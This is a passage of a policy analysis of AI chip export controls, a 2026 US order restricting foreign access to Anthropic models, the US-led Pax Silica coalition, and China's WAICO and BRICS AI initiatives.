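The older rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but left it unclear whether they could rent time on them abroad, and many rented it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a discussion recorded when the diffusion framework appeared, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of the demand to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

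The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to this trade with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it released on 16 November that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s, in a single centre or across several linked ones.

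A centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, and one that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Recommendation systems such as those on shopping and social media sites are exempt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

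The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips. American-headquartered companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A company's nationality therefore matters more than its location. An American company can equip a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one, and a Chinese company faces the rental limit in Frankfurt as much as in Kuala Lumpur. Companies from countries friendly to Washington can also face restrictions. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule immediately disrupts Israeli designers of advanced chips unless BIS has already approved them, because Israel is outside the groups whose designers can qualify as "authorized".

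BIS also warned countries that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system.

It is uncertain whether the rule will survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. BIS now holds that its 2023 rules covered such rentals all along, so some operators may face claims over business they believed was legal. A foreign operator could reasonably ask why the bill was necessary if BIS already had the authority. WilmerHale also sees a sign of division in Washington, because BIS's announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury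 and the National Security Council.

### The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users

All of these rules apply to hardware, and even the diffusion framework left foreigners free to use American models remotely. The Commerce Department restricted the use of models as well on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", by which BIS can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person was.

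The order followed the discovery that users could bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). The government had some reason to worry. Semafor's *US ends ban on exports of Anthropic’s advanced AI* (2026) notes that Mythos could reportedly find weaknesses in browsers and websites. But Americans can use a bypass as easily as foreigners can, so nationality was a poor measure of the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

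Americans lost access too, because Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted" companies and agencies, all American. It adds that Fable 5 was back on public sale worldwide by 1 July, and that Anthropic was discussing wider access to Mythos, including for international partners. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives 30 June as the end of the order, which means it lasted 18 days.

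Some of those who lost access were helping with defence. *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Cameron Kerry quotes her in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Brookings Institution, 2026) and accuses the administration of branding allies as adversaries.

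Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the order will lead to a different kind of tier, in which countries receive stronger or weaker versions of the same American system. The release of Mythos 5 only to American organisations on 26 June was an early example. But one short-lived order to one company is weak evidence of a lasting policy, and in November BIS removed the diffusion framework's control on model weights from its regulations.

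### Whether controls keep partners or drive them away

Supporters of selective access can point to the UAE, which promised investment and protection against diversion in return. Malaysia may be another example. Its trade minister said shortly before the November rule that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Washington wants this kind of transparency, although Malaysia may have had its own reasons, such as the strain on its electricity supply. The EU joined the American-led Pax Silica in the same month as the Anthropic order, so anger over that order did not keep it out of the group.

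Kerry takes the opposite view and expects the Anthropic order to weaken trust in American technology, much as Edward Snowden's leaks did in 2013, when Kerry was acting secretary of commerce. After the leaks revealed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic, European governments and customers began to look for alternatives to American technology. The EU's highest court later struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and the Obama administration's reforms did not fully restore trust. Kerry reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which are meant to give a country more control over the AI it uses.

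The Snowden case is good evidence that distrust can last for years after the policy that caused it has changed. The count of sovereign projects is weaker evidence, because many of them must have begun before June 2026, and Kerry also gives other motives for them, including secure supply chains and competitiveness. He names no government that replaced an American supplier because of the order. He also cites work by Brookings and its partners that found no country can develop AI entirely alone, so a country with a sovereign project may be hedging while continuing to use American chips.

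The order also undercut the government's own effort to sell American AI abroad. The Commerce Department was collecting proposals for its American AI Exports Program from 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). For more than half of June, the government was inviting companies to export American AI while barring foreigners from two of the most advanced American models.

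The coalition model helps explain why unpredictable rules make partners harder to keep. In the ten-state example, a benefit worth 1.5 was enough to keep a fourth member from leaving. If members think there is a one-in-five chance that the supplier will withdraw the benefit, the supplier must offer 1.875 to have the same effect, and more if they dislike risk. A stable rule that gives partners somewhat less may therefore be better at keeping them than a generous offer that can be withdrawn abruptly. The diffusion framework was predictable, since it fixed allocations for three years, but its low ranking of friendly countries turned some of them against it before it began.

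Partners can act on their distrust more easily with models than with chips. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate a step in the chip supply chain, so a country that loses access to American-controlled chips has few alternatives. Open-weight models, by contrast, follow the leading closed ones within months. The Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared little more than two weeks after the Anthropic order ended. Chip controls can probably keep most partners in the American supply system for some years, even if they resent the terms. Model controls are more likely to push them towards systems that nobody can switch off.

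The approval of the UAE companies G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027. By then, each must either become an American company under the rule or ask BIS to approve it again.

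## The Pax Silica coalition

Pax Silica is a coalition that governments choose to join by signing a declaration, whereas export rules classify countries whether or not they agree. The US State Department launched the coalition in December 2025 to build AI supply chains that depend less on China, from mines and power plants to chips and data centres. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs.

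### Who belongs

Seven governments signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, and *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), from Japan's Foreign Ministry, agree on this list. Some other lists are longer, probably because they include governments that attended without signing. For example, NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* include the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the founders. The UAE joined in January 2026 and the Netherlands in June.

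Member counts for the second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, also differ. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) names nine new members and gives a total of 22, while The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives 24. The State Department's list had ten new members, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and 24 fits the later counts better. ITIF, a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. On 1 December Helberg put the number at 26 and named Paraguay as the newest member, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines holds final say on Clark AI hub as talks continue* (2026); China has not signed.

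The table names 24 of the 26, those whose accession a government or a news report confirms.

| When they joined | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January and February 2026 | India, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Between February and June 2026 | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden |
| At or just before the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |
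| By December 2026 | Paraguay |

The European Commission signed for the EU, and at least five EU countries have also signed separately, so the number of signatories is not the same as the number of countries.

Together the members can build almost everything that advanced AI requires. They include the United States, which has most of the known computing power, and the Netherlands, home to ASML. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* adds Japan's chipmaking equipment, South Korea's advanced memory chips and Australia's minerals. The newer members mostly bring raw materials, money or transport routes. *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) quotes Helberg on the value of Norway's mineral reserves and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world.

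The coalition's largest gap is in manufacturing, because Taiwan, the home of TSMC, attended the founding summit only as a guest. The coalition also lacks refining. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%.

### What the three texts commit members to

Pax Silica has produced three political texts, each with a different set of signatories. None of them is a treaty.

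| Subject | Founding declaration (December 2025) | AI Opportunity statement (June 2026) | San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 26 so far | 35 | 10 |
| Supply chains | Partnerships on everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models | Joint research on energy, minerals, skills and chips | Fewer excessive dependencies, through diversified and trusted suppliers |
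| Access to technology | An effort to give trusted partners the full range of AI technology | Wider access to compute, and possible joint exports | A recognition that access should benefit both sides |
| Rules for AI | No clause | Support for rules that promote innovation and investment | No clause, but a proposed working group |
| Protecting technology | Cooperation in enforcing each member's own policies | No specific clause | A common definition of what needs protection |
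| Unfair trade | "Complementary actions as appropriate" | A general reference to fair competition | Coordinated efforts against economic coercion and market distortion |

The founding declaration makes limited demands of its members, who "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend". On sensitive technology, it refers to "our respective policies", which leaves each government free to set its own. It does not name China or any other target.

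NE Global printed a harsher version, in which members would reduce "coercive" dependencies ("excessive" in the signed text), coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern", and build only networks free from those countries' control. This version also credits Trump by name. NE Global does not explain where its text came from. If it was an American draft, the partners removed most of the language aimed at China before they signed.

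The second text is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Foreign Ministry. MLex summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the wording is milder. Signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and hope to champion a regulatory environment that favours growth. The statement does not require them to repeal any rule or refrain from passing new ones. A government with a strict AI law could sign it and argue, as most regulators would, that its law promotes innovation by increasing trust in AI products. The statement is also open to countries outside Pax Silica, and Bahrain signed without being a member, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The 35 signatures are therefore weak evidence of a common approach to regulation.

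The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 has fewer signatories and is more specific. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full text, which defines two things that members agree to safeguard:

- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They qualify if theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant security risks.
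- Critical infrastructure covers the physical and digital systems beneath those supply chains, including ports, transport and energy networks, and the platforms that manage them.

These definitions create no duty to act, but they could help Washington make demands later. Once a government has agreed that port terminals and logistics software are part of the AI supply chain, Washington can ask why a Chinese company still runs one. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence" for some participants, so partners could sign without adopting the new American term.

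The ten signatories are everyone who had joined by February: the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. No EU member has signed. Anews cited a Financial Times report that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, but none of the four appears to have announced a signature by early December. At a 1 December briefing on the coalition's progress, Helberg described the declaration as the work of the United States and nine partners. He was referring to the original ceremony, so his remark does not rule out later signatures, though the briefing would have been a natural place to announce them.

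### Money, shipping and industrial zones

The largest sum attached to Pax Silica so far is a $250 million fund, which Helberg cited in December. The fund can help prepare projects or attract other investors, but it cannot pay for a chip factory. By comparison, IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that ASML alone has put €1.7 billion into the French developer Mistral. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also describes proposed investment through Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala, which would matter more than the fund if it arrives.

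The shipping pilot, PaxPass, will start in Panama, where many goods for the AI industry pass through the canal. Jewish Insider reports that the United States has committed $50 million to it. (Bean gives $50 billion, which is almost certainly an error.) According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), PaxPass processes pre-approved shipments faster, verifies cargo, and uses AI software to assess risk. Trusted exporters' goods would spend less time in port.

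PaxPass could also help enforce export controls. Bean points out that real-time shipment data would make it easier to track AI chips and critical minerals. A second phase would extend the project to India, parts of Latin America and some countries outside Pax Silica, including Indonesia. Countries may therefore not need to join the coalition to get faster processing, which would make that benefit less useful as a reward for members.

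The Philippines has the most ambitious project, a 1,620-hectare hub at New Clark City for advanced manufacturing and logistics. Daily Tribune cites projections of up to 180 billion pesos in annual revenue and nearly 200,000 jobs. About 30 companies have expressed interest, but Helberg named none in December. He said the two governments were still negotiating the terms and that any arrangement would treat Philippine law as "sacrosanct". The United States and Kazakhstan also plan an economic security zone for minerals. The State Department has set up the Foundry School with Stanford University to train engineers and manufacturing managers.

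The five working groups that the State Department announced in San Francisco would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and AI security and resilience. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency, WAM, calls the groups "proposed" and reports that participants discussed what each could deliver within six months, or by about May 2027.

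Access to chips would be a much stronger reason to join than any of these projects, but the Commerce Department controls that access, and its licensing lists do not match the coalition's membership. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the department released the remote-access rule that tightened Singapore's access to advanced chips. The founding declaration's promise to "endeavor" to provide the full range of AI technology evidently did not prevent this.

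### Safety

None of the three texts contains a safety commitment. The founding declaration calls trustworthy systems essential to security without defining them, and mentions frontier models only once, in a list of technologies on which members might cooperate. The AI Opportunity statement calls for people to "test, deploy, and scale" secure and trusted AI, but does not specify who should test what or what should happen after a bad result. The San Francisco Declaration comes closest when it mentions misuse of sensitive technologies, but it focuses mainly on what hostile outsiders might do if they obtained them, rather than on what a model might do under its owner's control.

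This matches Helberg's account. The National reported that he told the June summit the United States views danger "in a practical way", in terms of threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security, and that he presented the careful release of advanced models as a way to protect partners from attack. Lokmat Times quotes him elsewhere as saying, "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation". Cyber security is a real safety problem, and theft of a powerful model could be disastrous. But protection against attacks and theft does not address the risk that a developer releases an unsafe model or that humans lose control of one.

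Pax Silica does not address testing, but several of its members run government institutes that evaluate advanced models, and the EU has binding rules. The coalition's members host the leading American developers and several suppliers that would be hard to replace, so they could make access to chips depend on independent testing, but they have not proposed this. The working group on security and resilience might take up the idea. However, the UAE's delegate discussed security and resilience with the cyber-security company CrowdStrike at the San Francisco retreat, which suggests that protecting models from attackers will come first.

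### Divisions among the members

When governments signed the June statement supporting wider access to AI, the Commerce Department's order still kept their citizens from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That may be true for the United States, but its partners get that protection only while the US government considers them trustworthy.

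Europe has joined with different aims. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty" and links it to a new package of measures to strengthen Europe's chip industry. Helberg, however, told the Financial Times that "digital sovereignty" leads countries to invest in duplicate systems and that Pax Silica would promote "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). The two sides also disagree about law. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell their models in Europe, and Lokmat Times reports that Helberg promised to resist "extraterritorial reach" in AI policy. Both could sign the June texts because neither mentions any particular law.

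A harder test of cohesion came in December over the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would further restrict ASML's sales of its older lithography machines to China, along with repairs and maintenance. The Netherlands, a member for less than six months, strongly opposes the bill, as does France. Their opposition technically does not break the founding declaration, which commits members only to cooperate on their respective policies, but it does show that the Dutch government will resist when the common aim would reduce ASML's orders. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that in the same week, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen named both the United States and China as countries that had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

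Other members keep ties with China's groupings. India and the UAE belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and Kazakhstan has joined WAICO as well as Pax Silica. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft American letter warning signatories of the coalition's declaration and of the AI Opportunity statement that they could not also join China's AI framework. The letter was only a draft, and The Standard still counted Kazakhstan in both groups in late November. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister promoted practical cooperation with Beijing in healthcare and manufacturing. Members seem willing to work with the United States to protect supply chains, but not to give up their dealings with China in return.

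Bean's count for June is 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan", which treats Taiwan as a participant without calling it a country. The coalition needs Taiwanese factories, but China claims the island, and a government that signed beside Taiwan as an equal would risk a quarrel with Beijing. Taiwan and rare earths are arguably the two most dangerous weak points in the supply chain, but Asia Times observes that Pax Silica offers nothing new on the first and no concrete proposals on the second.

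The gains are also uneven. Japan and South Korea already make things the United States needs, and Asia Times argues that signing pleases the Trump administration and lets them go ahead with their own semiconductor projects. A country that mainly exports minerals has less to bargain with, and if nobody builds refineries outside China, much of its ore will still have to go there. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks that even Europe, which has ASML, bargains weakly because it has no cohesive semiconductor policy.

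The coalition's structure probably adds to this inequality. Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with a general declaration and separate deals between Washington and each partner. Panama, Kazakhstan and the Philippines each negotiate alone with a much larger country. Mineral suppliers do have another option in FORGE, a separate American forum on critical minerals that, according to S&P Global, was launched at a meeting of 54 countries and the European Commission.

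### Whether the coalition is new

Helberg said in June that Pax Silica arose from a need for something more agile than the G7 or G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). In December he described its aim as the freedom to decide the future and placed the United States on the side of "builders" against people who see technology as a threat, according to SBS News' *헬버그 미 국무차관 "'팍스 실리카'는 미래 결정할 자유 위한 것"*. He told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar, whose relations are deeply hostile, had agreed by signing the same document that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies".

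China's foreign ministry objects to the coalition's whole design. Its spokesperson Mao Ning said on 16 November that AI should benefit all humanity, and that China opposes dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups, VOA reported. The complaint about ideology doesn't describe the coalition well, because its members include Sweden, Qatar and Kazakhstan, which have no common ideology. The complaint about exclusivity is stronger. The State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any country, but if it sends the letter it drafted in August, membership will become exclusive in the sense Mao described.

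Sceptics see Pax Silica as mostly existing policy under a new name, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. NE Global noted that an earlier American-led minerals partnership was still active when Pax Silica began. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the coalition appears to be the front end of an effort to promote American technology. Helberg himself calls the American AI Exports Program, which another department runs, the country's "signature AI diplomacy initiative". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* acknowledges that this is not the first attempt at such a coalition but still describes it as novel.

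The membership is the strongest argument that something has changed, because no comparable chip or minerals group had brought the EU, India, Israel, Qatar and Kazakhstan together on the whole chain from ore to AI models. As policy, though, Pax Silica has so far added little to what Washington was already doing with each partner separately. Bean supports the coalition and thinks it is the best available means of pursuing American technology policy, but he too found few tangible results. He suggested that by its first anniversary, on 12 December 2026, it should have concrete investments, contracts to buy specific minerals, construction under way or money from Congress. Eleven days before the anniversary, Helberg could cite the fund and the Foundry School, but he had no timetable for the Philippine hub.

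## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and BRICS

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's main AI grouping, is an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that any state may join. Unlike Pax Silica, it has a founding treaty and a permanent headquarters, but so far it has offered its members little that non-members cannot also get. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes new organisations that deal only with AI from older ones that add AI to their agenda. China uses both kinds, the new WAICO and the older, more loosely organised BRICS.

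### From an initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, identifies two of the initiative's principles as the groundwork for WAICO: national sovereignty over the use of AI, and the development of AI by countries as a global public good under the United Nations (UN). China then promoted AI capacity building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to technology) at the UN, where it and Zambia lead a group of states on the subject.

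Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The conference released an action plan the same day that calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" (reproduced in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

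Xi promoted the plan to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. By 17 June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the project as a response to the global South's call to close the digital divide. The emphasis had changed by the time states signed. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities, in order, as building capacity, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN, and does not include drafting guidelines among them.

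TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that before the signing on 16 July, no government had formally announced that it would join. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But WAICO is outside the UN system, and his presence does not give it a UN mandate.

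### Who joined and who stayed out

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). The table follows SESEC's list, which puts Russia in Asia.

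| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
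| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, one more than SESEC's list. The Business Times' *Waico* points out that none of the founders on 16 July belonged to the G7 or the EU. Serbia and Georgia are EU candidates, though.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks high, since the members have about 40% of the world's people according to ordinary population statistics. China accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

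AI capability is even more concentrated among the members, with China holding more of the world's known computing power than all the others combined. SESEC observes that most members have limited technology of their own. WAICO therefore consists of one country with leading AI developers and many that mainly want to use what those developers make.

### What the agreement sets up

A Council takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council can also admit states and intergovernmental organisations as observers and set up working groups. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a body of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development.

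Neither account covers how the Council votes or who pays for the organization. These details matter more than the list of aims because they will largely determine how much control China has. If each member has one vote, the others could easily outvote China, but few of them may want to if China pays for nearly everything.

The agreement is a treaty that states ratify, which is among the strongest forms of commitment, but its stated aims are much weaker. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the goal as AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC adds a general aim of reducing risks. It would be hard to tell whether a state had breached aims this broad. Neither summary mentions a duty to test advanced models, report accidents or admit inspectors, so a government could probably ratify the agreement without changing its AI policy.

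China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to approve it. Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin later signed a decree accepting it, as Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November.

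It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Klerk, gives 26 November as the date of both Russia's decree and the agreement, and may have confused the two. In November EconoTimes still described WAICO as preparing to become fully operational. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* cites Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that China will manage WAICO's operations in the meantime.

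### Training, weather warnings and free models

Xi opened the 2026 Shanghai conference with several offers to developing countries, which Caixin Global lists in an AI-generated summary:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years
- centres for applying AI, set up with regional groups that include ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS
- Mazu, a Chinese AI system for early weather warnings, in 30 countries

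The training offer is modest. Split evenly among WAICO's other 37 signatories, the places would come to about 27 each a year, and the signatories will have to share them with developing countries that have not signed. The centres and the weather system will also reach countries outside WAICO. Thailand, for example, has not signed, but its prime minister attended the conference and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders.

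China's most valuable offer is probably its open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. TNW reports that at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, China presented its low-cost open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. In Shanghai, Guterres praised China's open models and called open source essential to making AI accessible, according to Caixin Global.

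Open-weight models are easy to share with a large group because copying them costs almost nothing. A new member doesn't leave less for the others, as it might with scarce chips. But a developer in Germany or India can download Qwen as easily as one in Cambodia, so the models give no country a reason to join WAICO or stay in it. They may still win China goodwill, customers and engineers who know its technology. WAICO is large and appears to require little of its members, as the model of coalition stability predicts for a group without exclusive benefits. However, it is too new for any member to have had a reason to leave.

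China could make membership more valuable by giving only members cheap computing power or early access to models. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which describes a WAICO fund for training and for computing infrastructure in developing countries. SESEC's list of priorities includes no such fund. The institute strongly favours China's approach over the American one, so its description is weak evidence that the money exists. Guterres said the UN would soon propose its own development fund for AI.

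### Capability or dependence

One way to judge these offers is by what a country would keep if China withdrew its help. People trained in courses would keep their skills, and downloaded models would still work. Local engineers could also adapt open-weight models to their own language without asking the developer.

But downloading a model is much easier than running it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. A government could afford that many chips for its own ministries, but it would need far more to serve its whole population.

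American export rules determine who may buy such chips. The licence requirement that Washington extended in November covers three WAICO members (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) and Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, so WAICO membership alone does not explain which countries it covers. A country that cannot buy enough chips can rent computing power from a Chinese company, but that company could stop the service.

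Cambodia shows how a country could gain useful technology while becoming dependent. Prime Minister Hun Manet told the Shanghai conference that developing countries needed practical results, including broader access to advanced models and computing power. Open-weight models meet the request for model access, but none of the offers that Caixin Global lists clearly meets the more expensive request for computing power. Hun Manet also announced a draft national AI strategy and new cyber-security laws. These will matter for Cambodia's independence because a government that relies on foreign computing needs its own rules on where data goes and who can read it.

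Kazakhstan has more bargaining power. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The office could bring jobs and a say in regional projects, and the bridge would make Chinese services easier to use. But Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants and belongs to Pax Silica, so it can look elsewhere if China's terms become unattractive. Having a choice of suppliers may protect a country better than any single offer, as long as both suppliers allow it.

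### China's own rules

China requires much more of AI companies at home than WAICO seems likely to require of its members. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The service's output must also uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese standards committee published a separate AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework covers wider dangers, including loss of human control over AI, but it is guidance and has less legal force than the interim measures.

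The interim measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to services that a Chinese company offers only abroad. They do not bind WAICO's other members, and SESEC reports that the organisation respects national sovereignty. A Kenyan ministry that downloads Qwen therefore has no guarantee that anyone has assessed it for use in Kenya.

Chinese rules could still spread indirectly. A model trained to satisfy Chinese censors may avoid the same subjects when used in another country, although further training can remove some of these limits. Technical standards could have a longer-lasting effect. The Zhongjiao institute expects WAICO to coordinate how members classify the risks of large models and how transparent they require algorithms to be. If members adopted Chinese standards for both, Chinese companies would already comply, while their competitors would have to adapt.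 This hasn't happened yet, and common standards could also help members by making it easier to switch suppliers.

### BRICS as a looser group

BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. At their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, its leaders adopted a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role and supported open-source cooperation. The statement is only a declaration, and members could agree on it easily because it left each free to regulate AI in its own way.

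At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, Xi made the more practical suggestion of a BRICS open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, as alternatives to costly or proprietary Western systems (The Daily Jagran, 2026). The open-source community would leave members more independent, because they could keep copies of what they build together. Users of the cloud platform would depend on whoever owns the machines, and their data may fall under the laws of the owner's country. The Daily Jagran does not report that the other leaders agreed to either proposal.

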